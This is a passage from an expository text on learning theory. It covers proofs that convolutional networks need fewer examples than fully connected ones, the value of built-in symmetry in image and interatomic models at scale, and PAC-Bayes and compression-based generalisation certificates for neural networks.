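The finite-class bound fits this argument, because its penalty grows with the number of functions. But a smaller upper bound for convolutional networks doesn't prove that fully connected networks need more data. A fully connected network can compute the same function as a convolutional one if its unneeded weights are zero and the rest are equal across positions, and training might find such weights even when the architecture doesn't require them. A proof that fully connected networks need more data therefore has to take the training algorithm into account.

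### Why fully connected training needs more examples

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a gap in sample efficiency that holds for many standard ways of training. They start from the fact that rotating every training and test input in the same way does not change a fully connected network's predictions, apart from the randomness of its starting weights. This is because each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the input coordinates, and rotating the input and the weights together leaves that sum unchanged. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely in every orientation, and each gradient step rotates along with the data. The symmetry holds at any depth and width, including with momentum and ordinary weight decay.

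A toy task shows how rotation invariance can increase a learner's error. Each input has d coordinates, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. A rotation-invariant learner can use only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. If it has seen fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of all new inputs are at right angles to every training example. It has no information about their labels and gets half of them wrong, so its error is at least 25%. By contrast, a filter one coordinate wide, with its outputs summed over all positions, has a single weight, and one example is enough to determine the sign of that weight.

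The main theorem uses Gaussian inputs with 2d coordinates. The label indicates whether the sum of the squares of the first d coordinates exceeds that of the last d. If a learner is unaffected by rotations of its input and succeeds on this task, it must do equally well on every rotated version of the task. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, so the number of clearly different versions grows exponentially with d². Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so the learner needs on the order of d² labels to identify the right version. A small convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d, helped considerably by a pooling step that already adds up each half of the input separately.

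That theorem doesn't specify its constants, but a companion result for regression gives numbers. The target is a sum of the squared coordinates with unknown weights. With 1,000 coordinates, any rotation-blind method needs at least 451,349 examples to reduce its squared error to 10% of the target's mean square, while a convolutional network needs at most 1,000.

Adam, the optimiser behind many large models, rescales each weight separately, so rotating the input data can affect how well a fully connected network learns, but reordering the coordinates of every input in the same way does not. Li and colleagues proved a weaker result for methods unaffected by reordering than for those unaffected by rotation. Their task uses images made of a single row of d pixels, two of them white, and the label says whether the white pixels touch or have a one-pixel gap between them. A fully connected network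 trained with Adam needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25% error, which is 100,000 for a row of a million pixels. A convolutional network that fits its training data has zero error after seven examples, with 95% probability.

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, pointed out that sums of squares bear little resemblance to photographs, and analysed a task closer to vision. An image consists of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains either a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label indicates which. Everything else is noise. The table gives the number of examples needed for a fixed noise level, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

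| Network | Built in | Examples needed | With k = d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | neither | at least k²d | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | locality | between kd and k(k + d) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | locality and weight sharing | at most k + d | 200 |

Lahoti and colleagues attribute one factor of k in the fully connected network's sample requirement to finding the patches, and another to learning the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second.

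Locality can also reduce computation. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, describe problems whose label depends on a few neighbouring input bits. Gradient descent solves them efficiently with a convolutional network, but the gradients of a fully connected network of reasonable size are too small for a finite-precision computer to use.

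### How much a symmetry is worth

For simpler models, the gain from invariance has an exact formula. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) averages any trained predictor's outputs over all transformed copies of the input. This makes the predictor invariant by removing the part that violates the symmetry. If the target is invariant and the transformations do not change the distribution of inputs, averaging lowers the expected squared error by exactly the mean square of the removed part. This holds however the predictor was trained, which justifies the common practice of averaging a model's predictions over several rotated or flipped copies of an image.

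For linear regression with d independent Gaussian inputs, n > d + 1 examples and noise variance σ², they calculate the expected reduction as

σ² · a / (n − d − 1)

where a is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that averaging removes. Suppose that d is 100, n is 201 and σ² is 1. Ordinary least squares then has an expected excess error of 1.00.

A simple nontrivial group has two elements, the identity and a flip of the sign of the input's first coordinate. If the target is invariant to the flip, averaging over the group sets the first weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so a = 1 and the excess error falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. The excess error falls to 0.01 if the target is invariant to every reordering of the coordinates, because averaging then replaces each weight with the mean of all the weights, which gives a = 99. The reduction shrinks with more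 data, since the unconstrained excess error is only 0.10 with 1,101 examples.

More flexible models have more to gain from a small group. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a method that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The error is at most proportional to

( σ² · V / n )^( s / (s + d/2) )

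where s measures the smoothness of the target, d is the dimension of the inputs, and V is the volume of the input space after merging all inputs that the symmetry treats as equivalent. A finite group divides V by the number of its elements, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that number. For a target invariant to quarter turns, the group has four elements, so 10,000 images are worth 40,000. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3 and the bound on the error falls by a factor of about 2.5. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by a constant.

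A continuous group also lowers d, by at most the group's dimension. The group of rotations in space has dimension 3 and the positions of 20 atoms have 60 dimensions, so d would fall from 60 to 57. With s = 60, this raises the exponent only from 0.667 to 0.678. Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider their results relevant to neural networks because some networks behave like kernel methods in certain regimes, but they prove nothing about networks outside those regimes.

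### Where the argument breaks down

All these proofs assume that the target is exactly symmetric. A classifier invariant to half turns cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9. More generally, if the correct outputs for an input and its rotated copy differ by 1, an invariant model is off by at least 0.5 on one of them, and more data will not help. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) states that a strictly equivariant model's error is at least proportional to the target's departure from equivariance. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, extend the theory to partial and approximate symmetries and give conditions under which a model performs best if it also departs somewhat from equivariance.

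The proofs also assume that the network has the symmetry its designers intended, but convolutional image classifiers often lack it. A convolutional layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, except near the edges of the image, but most networks also shrink the image between layers, which can break this equivariance. If a network keeps every second pixel of the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the result is 0, 0, 0. After a shift by one pixel, the same step gives 1, 1, 1. This is *aliasing*, in which detail too fine for the sampling grid appears as a false coarse pattern. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU also cause aliasing, because they create fine detail absent from their input.

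*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured equivariance error in hundreds of trained image classifiers by calculating how fast the output changes under a very small shift. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling layers and nonlinearities. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and exchange information between all of them, were often more equivariant after training than convolutional networks. The measurement covers only small shifts, so it doesn't show what happens when an object moves across most of the image.

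A more basic obstacle to a guarantee is that the constrained class is still enormous. The small Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels is convolutional, and its finite-class penalty is about 19 with 32-bit weights and 50,000 images. A symmetry equivalent to a hundredfold increase in data would only reduce the penalty to 1.9, still leaving the bound vacuous. Penalties based on the size of the weights may not reflect the benefit at all. *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019) derives such bounds for convolutional and locally connected networks and finds that they have the same form, up to logarithmic factors. These bounds therefore reflect almost none of the benefit of weight sharing, although Lahoti and colleagues proved that it can reduce the number of examples needed by a large factor.

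The theorems on sample size compare two learners on a task with a known structure. A developer can use them to choose an architecture but cannot get from them an upper limit on the error of a network trained on photographs. (Exact equivariance is itself a guarantee that holds for every input, but like others of that kind it does not limit the error rate.)

### Preferring a symmetry without enforcing it

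Wilson concludes that designers should prefer symmetric functions without excluding any others. The penalised polynomial from the curve-fitting example illustrates this approach, and its degree can be much higher than fifteen. At degree 150, it still fits both simple and complicated curves reasonably well, although it can also fit pure noise exactly.

The kind of preference a prior expresses can affect which model is selected. In an example from a standard textbook, Bayesian model selection chooses a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to a poor prior, although it seems to support limiting the model class. The prior treats all coefficients alike, which makes a high-degree polynomial unlikely to produce realistic data.

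*Residual pathway priors* apply the same idea to symmetry in networks. As *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (2021) describes, each layer is the sum of an equivariant part and an unrestricted part. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) writes out the penalty. Leaving aside the bias terms, it is

‖W₁‖² / 2σ₁² + ‖W₂‖² / 2σ₂²

where W₁ holds the weights behind the equivariant part, W₂ holds the unrestricted weights, and σ₂ is much smaller than σ₁. If σ₂ is a tenth of σ₁, an unrestricted weight costs 100 times as much as an equivariant one of the same size. Training therefore uses the unrestricted part only where it improves the fit considerably.

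According to Wilson, such a model did as well on molecules as one with rotational symmetry built in, and became almost perfectly equivariant after training on very little data. When the symmetry was only approximate or absent, it did much better than the constrained model. This is good evidence that a soft bias can replace a hard one when the designer knows which symmetry to prefer. The designer still has to work out the equivariant layer.

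The proof by Li and colleagues is consistent with Wilson's view. It applies to training methods that are unaffected by rotating the coordinate system, and a penalty that favours convolutional weights makes training depend on the coordinate system. A fully connected network with such a penalty could in principle learn as fast as a convolutional one. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fully connected networks learned convolutional structure with a suitable regulariser. Ordinary weight decay would not achieve this, because it penalises all directions equally.

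Wilson also points to the vision transformers that ended up more equivariant than convolutional networks, and suggests that transformers have a soft bias toward compressible solutions, which include symmetric functions. The measurements do not distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the symmetry comes more from *data augmentation* (training on shifted, cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images) than from the architecture. Gruver and colleagues, who include Wilson, note that vision transformers match convolutional networks when they have enough data and well-chosen augmentation. The convolutional networks in the comparison were also not exactly equivariant, so the result does not show that learning a symmetry works better than enforcing it properly.

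### Whether built-in symmetry pays at scale

A constraint that reduces the number of training examples needed may not be worth having when data are plentiful. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but that general methods using more computation do better in the long run. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, was designed without built-in rotational symmetry and trained with data augmentation.

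*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, translations and reflections, using simulations of rigid objects that fall and collide. With few training examples, the equivariant model did far better, but data augmentation closed this gap when the standard model trained for thousands of passes over the data. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model had about half the test loss of the standard model at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

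The loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.268) for the standard model and C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one, where C is the compute budget. If extrapolated, the fitted curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, far outside the tested range. The confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the data are not enough to determine whether the gap closes. Brehmer and colleagues also measured compute in idealised operations, and real training times for the same count differed by up to a factor of ten. Equivariant layers tend to use current hardware less efficiently, which could cancel a twofold advantage.

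Most of the later evidence comes from *interatomic potentials*, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Energy does not change when the whole group rotates, and the forces rotate with it, so the symmetry is exact. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecular structures. The loss fell with computation C as C^(−0.14) for the unconstrained network and as C^(−0.40) for eSEN, the most elaborate equivariant one. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 28% in the unconstrained network and 60% in eSEN, so eSEN's advantage grows with scale.

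Adding a loss term that penalised violations of the symmetry did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. This is evidence against soft biases, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried only one such penalty, which in effect augments the data with five rotated copies of each example. They did not test residual pathway priors.

Symmetry alone probably does not explain the difference in exponents. Rotations account for only three of a molecule's many dimensions, and in kernel theory removing three dimensions barely changes the rate. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out this mismatch and call for a new theory. The four architectures also differ in other ways, such as how many atoms enter each message between parts of the network. Every version of eSEN has rotational symmetry built in, yet the exponent improved when the network used more detailed geometric features, so at least part of the gain must come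 from better features.

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against building symmetry into the architecture. Its model, PET, has 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for predicting which materials are stable, PET reached an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. On a set of molecular benchmarks, a smaller PET model had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET needed more passes over the data but ran faster for a given accuracy.

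These results make it likely that the scaling study used a weak example of an unconstrained network. They do not refute the steeper curves, because Bigi and colleagues did not measure how loss falls with computation. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that a steeper curve need not mean better accuracy on small datasets, and calls for more side-by-side comparisons of augmentation and built-in equivariance.

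Dataset size may affect the outcome of some of these comparisons. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) compares plain augmentation with a transformer trained to respect rotations in its internal representation. The second method was clearly better with one million molecules. With larger datasets of up to four million, the two had similar energy errors, but the second method still predicted forces better.

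PET is unconstrained only with respect to rotation. Bigi and colleagues estimate that a model would have to see two transformed copies of a structure to learn reflection through a point from data, and about 20,000 to learn rotation. Learning rotation is feasible because large datasets already contain similar structures in many orientations. Translation would require about a million copies, even in a small repeating cell, and reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would require 30 factorial, or about 3 × 10³². Nearly all modern potentials, including PET, therefore build in symmetry under translation and reordering.

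A learned symmetry also remains inexact. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores potentials on rotational equivariance. Most architectures with built-in symmetry reach 1.000, while the PET family scores close to zero. A small violation may have little effect on average accuracy and still change a particular simulation. In one test by Bigi and colleagues, a titanium crystal started in a symmetric but unstable structure. An exactly equivariant model would have left it there, because the forces on the atoms cancel, but PET's slight asymmetry pushed it into a different structure. The new structure was more stable, so the error was arguably useful, but an automated workflow that relies on the original symmetry could go wrong. Averaging PET's predictions over a grid of rotations reduced the asymmetry without removing it, which delayed the change in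 structure but did not prevent it.

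## Bounds based on a prior preference among functions

A small change to the proof of the finite-class bound gives each function its own penalty, so a preference for simple or symmetric functions can tighten the guarantee. Such bounds gave the first informative guarantees for networks with far more weights than training examples, although they usually apply to a modified version of the network people would use.

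### Unequal shares of the failure probability

In the finite-class proof, the failure probability δ covers the chance of being misled about any function in the class, and each function gets an equal share, δ/|H|. The shares can also be unequal. A *prior*, chosen before seeing the data, gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and h can then have the share δ · P(h).

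By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error of one fixed function exceeds its training error on n examples by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ · P(h) and solving for t gives a margin that depends on h. Since the shares add up to at most δ, with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

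This is the *countable-hypothesis bound*. "Countable" means that the class may be infinite, as long as its functions can be put in a numbered list. Wilson points out that neural networks meet this condition because a computer stores each weight with finite precision.

For the polynomial classifiers with 32-bit coefficients and 10,000 training examples, the penalty was 5.9 percentage points for the class of quadratics and 13.4 for the class of polynomials of degree fifteen. A prior can instead be placed on the larger class alone, with half its weight spread evenly over the quadratics and half evenly over the whole class. A fitted quadratic then still has a penalty of 5.9 points, and any other polynomial has 13.4. Splitting the prior introduces a factor of 2, but this bound limits error in only one direction, which cancels that factor. The soft bias therefore gives as good a guarantee as the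 hard constraint when a quadratic fits the data well, and it still allows a more complicated fit when one doesn't.

The bound holds even if the prior does not describe how the data arose and the training procedure does not use it. If training returns a function h with little prior weight, ln(1/P(h)) is large and the bound is loose.

Choosing the prior after seeing the training data makes the bound false. If somebody trains a network on 60,000 examples and then gives that network a prior weight of 1, the penalty at 95% confidence would be 0.5 percentage points, even if the network were a lookup table that stores the training labels and fails on everything else. A different dataset would have given the entire allowed failure probability δ to a different function, so the shares over all possible datasets would add up to far more than δ.

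### Turning the prior into a code

Any method of writing functions down as strings of bits supplies a prior. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, the values of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the length of a string in bits, add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). A function with a description of ℓ bits can therefore have the prior weight 2^(−ℓ), and the bound becomes

true error ≤ training error + √( (ℓ · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

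For a model stored in 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, and trained on 60,000 examples, the numerator at 95% confidence is 5,545 + 3. Dividing by 120,000 gives 0.046, and the square root is 0.215, so the penalty is about 21.5 percentage points. For a one-megabyte model the penalty is 6.8, or 680 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has an error of 90%, and the penalty alone exceeds that for any file larger than about 17.5 kilobytes. A penalty of five points would require a file of about 54 bytes.

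The formula guarantees nothing about a network that memorises random labels. A random label in ten classes takes 3.3 bits to store, so 60,000 of them take up about 25 kilobytes. This makes the penalty 1.07, without counting the bits that identify the images.

An ordinary file does not mark its own end, and including that information adds a negligible 2 · ln ℓ or so to the numerator here. The shortest possible description of a function is the shortest program that produces it, and the length of that program is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Nobody can compute this length in general, but the size of any file that stores the function is an upper limit on it and therefore gives a valid bound. In Wilson's account, a developer only has to train a model with any optimiser, measure its training error, and put the size of the stored file into the formula.

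The architecture and the software that loads the file add nothing to ℓ, provided that nobody used the training data to choose them. If a developer tries many settings and keeps the best, the description must also identify that setting, which adds only 20 bits for a choice among a million.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

A file records every weight to a definite precision, but changing the last digits often barely changes the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds leave this irrelevant detail out of the complexity penalty. They apply to a *randomised classifier*, which is a probability distribution Q over weight settings. For each new input, the classifier draws a fresh network from Q and uses its prediction.

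David McAllester proved the classic bound in 1999. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state it in a later, slightly sharper form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. The prior P is now a probability distribution over weight settings, again chosen without using the training data. KL(Q‖P) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if Q and P are identical and grows as Q concentrates on networks that have low probability under P. The last term, ln(2√n/δ), is only about 9 for 60,000 examples and 95% confidence.

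The bound holds for all Q at once, so a developer can choose Q after seeing the data, and can even train it by minimising the right-hand side. Researchers call Q the "posterior", but it does not have to be derived from P by Bayes' rule.

Suppose P gives equal probability to each of 2^8000 networks. If Q always returns one particular network, the divergence is 8,000 bits and the penalty is about 21.5 points, as before. If 2^7000 of the networks fit the training data equally well and Q gives equal probability to each of those, the divergence is 1,000 bits and the penalty drops to about 7.7 points. The penalty is smaller because it doesn't matter which of the 2^7000 networks the classifier draws.

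A tighter version replaces the difference between the two errors with another divergence:

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), and a numerical search finds the largest true error that satisfies the inequality. The improvement is greatest when training error is low. For the 1,000-byte model, which makes no training errors, the bound on true error falls from 21.5% to 8.8%.

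### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes certificates for networks with two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. They added noise to each weight in turn to see how much it could change without hurting accuracy. That test fails in a large network, where changing almost any single weight has no effect.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, successfully applied the idea to networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. They hypothesised that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, finds good solutions only where a large surrounding region of weight settings is almost as good. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For Q, they used a Gaussian distribution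 around the trained weights, with a separate variance for every weight, and adjusted its centre and variances to minimise the bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, which are independent of the data. Centring the prior there instead of at zero matters because much of a trained network's distance from zero was already present before training.

Dziugaite and Roy's randomised classifier, based on a network with 471,000 weights, had a test error of 3.4%, and the bound on its true error was 16.1%. The divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 930 bytes. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, compared with an error of 50% for guessing. A VC bound would have been vacuous, since the best known upper limits on the VC dimension of these networks range from 26 million to 187 million. When the network was trained on random labels, the divergence rose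 to 201,131 nats and the bound correctly became vacuous.

Their method depends on retraining the network to improve the bound. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) instead used compression tools that engineers had developed to fit networks onto phones. For ten-class MNIST, they deleted 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and rounded the rest to 16 shared values, which produced a file of 8.1 kilobytes. Adding noise to the remaining weights, as PAC-Bayes allows, reduced the effective size to 6.23 kilobytes and gave a bound of 46%.

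On ImageNet, a compressed MobileNet had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and misclassified 35% of its training images. The upper bound on its true error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, but it was too loose to help anyone decide whether to deploy a network. Zhou and colleagues estimated that a network with an effective size of about 30 kilobytes and 90% training accuracy would have a sharp bound.

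They also proved a converse result: if a training method overfits on average, the networks it produces cannot all compress well, because an overfitted network must retain information about which examples it was trained on. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained on more heavily randomised labels lost accuracy sooner as pruning increased.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, build the compression into training. They write the network's D weights as

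θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ holds the random starting weights, P is here a fixed random matrix, and w contains only d adjustable numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training changes only w. The method then rounds the entries of w to a few learned values and stores them in a code that gives common values shorter strings. Since θ₀ and the matrix do not depend on the data, the file needs to contain only w, the list of values and a few settings, including d itself. A harder problem can use a larger d.

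This reduced the LeNet-5 file for MNIST from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the bound from 46% to 11.6%. The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence for five datasets.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Prior fixed without data | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
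| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | not tested | 40.9% |

When the prior comes from another dataset, θ₀ is the weights of a network trained on that dataset, for instance on ImageNet before CIFAR-10. The bound remains valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. This prior improves the bound because the adjustments for the new task have a shorter description, which gives a formal reason for starting from a pre-trained network.

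Lotfi and colleagues also used the bound to study why networks generalise. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network compressed better than a fully connected one with the same 500,000 weights, and so had a better certificate. When the pixels were shuffled, the fully connected network did better. With shuffled labels, every certificate was at 100%. On rotated digits, networks with built-in rotational symmetry compressed better than networks without it. Description-length bounds therefore reflect the benefit of an architecture that suits the data, which bounds based on the size of the weights largely fail to do. Training on all the examples at once instead of in small random batches gave almost the same certificate on MNIST (11.2%), so the randomness of SGD is not essential to the guarantee.

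### Learning the prior from the training data

The smallest numbers in the table come from priors that depend on part of the training data, which is valid if the bound uses only the other part. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this method on randomised networks that they trained by minimising PAC-Bayes bounds. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, a prior centred on random weights gave an error bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. When they instead trained the centre of the prior on half of the images and computed the bound on the other half, the bound fell to 1.55% and the test error to 1.04%.

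They also chose the training settings by comparing certificates, without a separate validation set. Even a search over 42 million combinations would have added less than 0.001 to the right-hand side of the kl bound.

The objection is that almost all the learning happens before the bound applies. In the MNIST example, the network at the centre of the learned prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final classifier. On CIFAR-10, a 15-layer network whose prior had used 70% of the data received a certificate of 16.7%. Its test error was 14.8%, compared with 14.9% for the prior's central network. Lotfi and colleagues showed that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to such a prior, with the remaining data as a test set, gives a bound as good as or better than many published ones. The certificate is still correct, but it limits only the effect of the last adjustment and does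 not explain why the first stage of training produced a good network. It also requires holding back labelled data, as any test-set bound does.

Differential privacy makes it possible to learn the prior from the same examples that enter the bound. A training procedure is *differentially private* if replacing any one example hardly changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. DP-SGD, the usual method, caps the influence of each example on every training step and adds random noise. A prior trained in this way can depend only weakly on the data, and the bound remains valid with an extra charge κ for that dependence:

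kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + κ + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n

The term κ is an upper limit on the *approximate max-information*, a measure of how much the output of training reveals about the dataset. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2018 with a stricter form of privacy, but in practice they had to approximate the private procedure, and the guarantee did not formally cover the approximation. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, derive explicit values of κ for the weaker forms of privacy that DP-SGD provides. The table gives their results for an MNIST network with 1.2 million weights. The complexity term in the table is the whole right-hand side of the inequality.

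| Prior | Training error of Q | Complexity term | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the data | 10.4% | 0.136 | 32.5% |
| DP-SGD, each example used once | 16.3% | 0.034 | 27.3% |
| DP-SGD, repeated random batches | 14.4% | 0.025 | 23.3% |

The private priors led to higher training error, but the complexity term fell enough to tighten the bound overall. The same theory gives a bound of 24.8% for the privately trained network with repeated random batches, without further optimisation of Q.

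On CIFAR-10, a private prior gave an error bound of 75.7% for a network with 13.2 million weights, whereas a prior independent of the data gave a vacuous bound. The network was a poor classifier, with a training error of 64.8%. Compression gives smaller error bounds on both datasets, at 11.6% and 58.2%. But private priors need neither a compressed network nor a separate portion of the data, and their bounds account for the whole of training. Lampert and colleagues warn against treating their bounds as a guide for practitioners.

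### Which model the certificate covers

Somebody who installs a network wants a guarantee for that network, but PAC-Bayes certificates usually cover the randomised classifier instead. In the MNIST experiment with a random prior, the randomised classifier had a test error of 5.1%, while the fixed network at the centre of Q, which the certificate does not cover, had a test error of 2.6%.

One answer is to deploy the randomised network, which is the model the certificate covers. With a learned prior this barely affects accuracy, since the randomised and fixed networks in the MNIST experiment had almost identical test errors. Another is to take a vote over all the networks in Q, weighted by their probability. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks by weight are wrong too, so the true error of the vote is at most twice that of Q. The 1.55% certificate for Q therefore gives a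 3.1% certificate for the vote, which always gives the same answer for the same input.

Wilson replies that randomness is optional, because the countable-hypothesis bound applies to a single fixed network. This is true, but the network then needs a short description, which in practice has meant compressing it. Wilson adds that networks trained in a small random subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, so the guarantee may cover a model worth using.

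The ImageNet result shows the limits of that reply. Lotfi and colleagues certified a 46.3-kilobyte network with an error bound near 94%. With about 1.28 million training images, the kl form of the bound implies that such a network misclassified more than 70% of its own training images, too many for it to replace the original in practice. The same calculation for the 0.38-kilobyte MNIST network gives a training error of about 4%, so that network is much closer to being usable.

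Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, prove a bound for the original, fixed network. Leaving out constants and some correction terms, it has the form

true error ≤ margin error + KL(Q‖P) / 2n + c · exp(−min(c₂γ², c₁γ))

The margin error is the share of training examples on which the score of the correct answer does not exceed every other score by at least γ. The last term shrinks as γ grows, because small random changes to the weights are then less likely to change the answer. With suitable Gaussian distributions, the divergence splits into the weights' squared distance from their starting values and a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A weight that moved far in training therefore needs to have little effect on the loss when it varies, while a weight that barely moved can have more.

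In experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, the bound fell with more training data and rose with more random labels, even though training error stayed at zero. They did not try to make the bound numerically tight, so they answer the objection in principle but do not provide a useful guarantee.

### Why a valid certificate may not explain generalisation

A generalisation bound can be valid without identifying why the original network generalises. To explain generalisation, we also need to know which part of the bound mainly determines its value and whether that part changes with the difficulty of the problem.

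Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues by varying the number of training examples on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The original network usually has almost no training error, but the compressed network had a large training error, which rose with more data until it was close to that network's test error. The divergence from the prior, which is supposed to measure complexity, stayed almost flat. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because it starts from a high training error, and that it may measure the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises.

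This criticism fits the ImageNet certificate well, since most of the 93.5% is training error. It fits the best MNIST certificate less well, because training error is about 4% and the complexity penalty makes up more than seven of the 11.6 percentage points.

The flat divergence is also weaker evidence than it looks. A file that stores a fixed number of rounded weights has roughly the same length however many examples the network was trained on, and Zhang and Louis appear to have kept the number of weights fixed along each curve. The full method chooses that number for each problem, and the file grew from 0.38 kilobytes for MNIST to 46.3 for ImageNet. The bound can also tighten with more examples while the divergence stays constant, since the formula divides the divergence by the number of examples. The audit does establish that a low bound alone is poor evidence about the cause of generalisation.

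Zhang and Louis found a similar problem in a widely used PAC-Bayes measure based on the size of the weights. It gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors clearly differed. A bound based on the prior probability of the learned function, instead of its weights, ranked the three datasets correctly.

Lotfi and colleagues are cautious about how much their bounds explain. They show that compressible networks generalise, but do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise. Their bounds also give stronger guarantees for networks with fewer weights, but in practice larger networks tend to generalise better. They suggest that, with a better compression method, larger networks might turn out to have shorter descriptions than smaller ones.

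## Description-length bounds for language models

The compressed networks behind the image certificates fit into files of 0.4 to 46 kilobytes. Language models are far larger, and text lacks the bounded loss and independent examples that made those certificates possible.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is one bit when p is 1/2 and about 20 bits when p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily close to zero, the loss has no maximum, and Hoeffding's inequality requires one. For GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, a bound is vacuous if it exceeds 15.62 bits per token, which is the loss from giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

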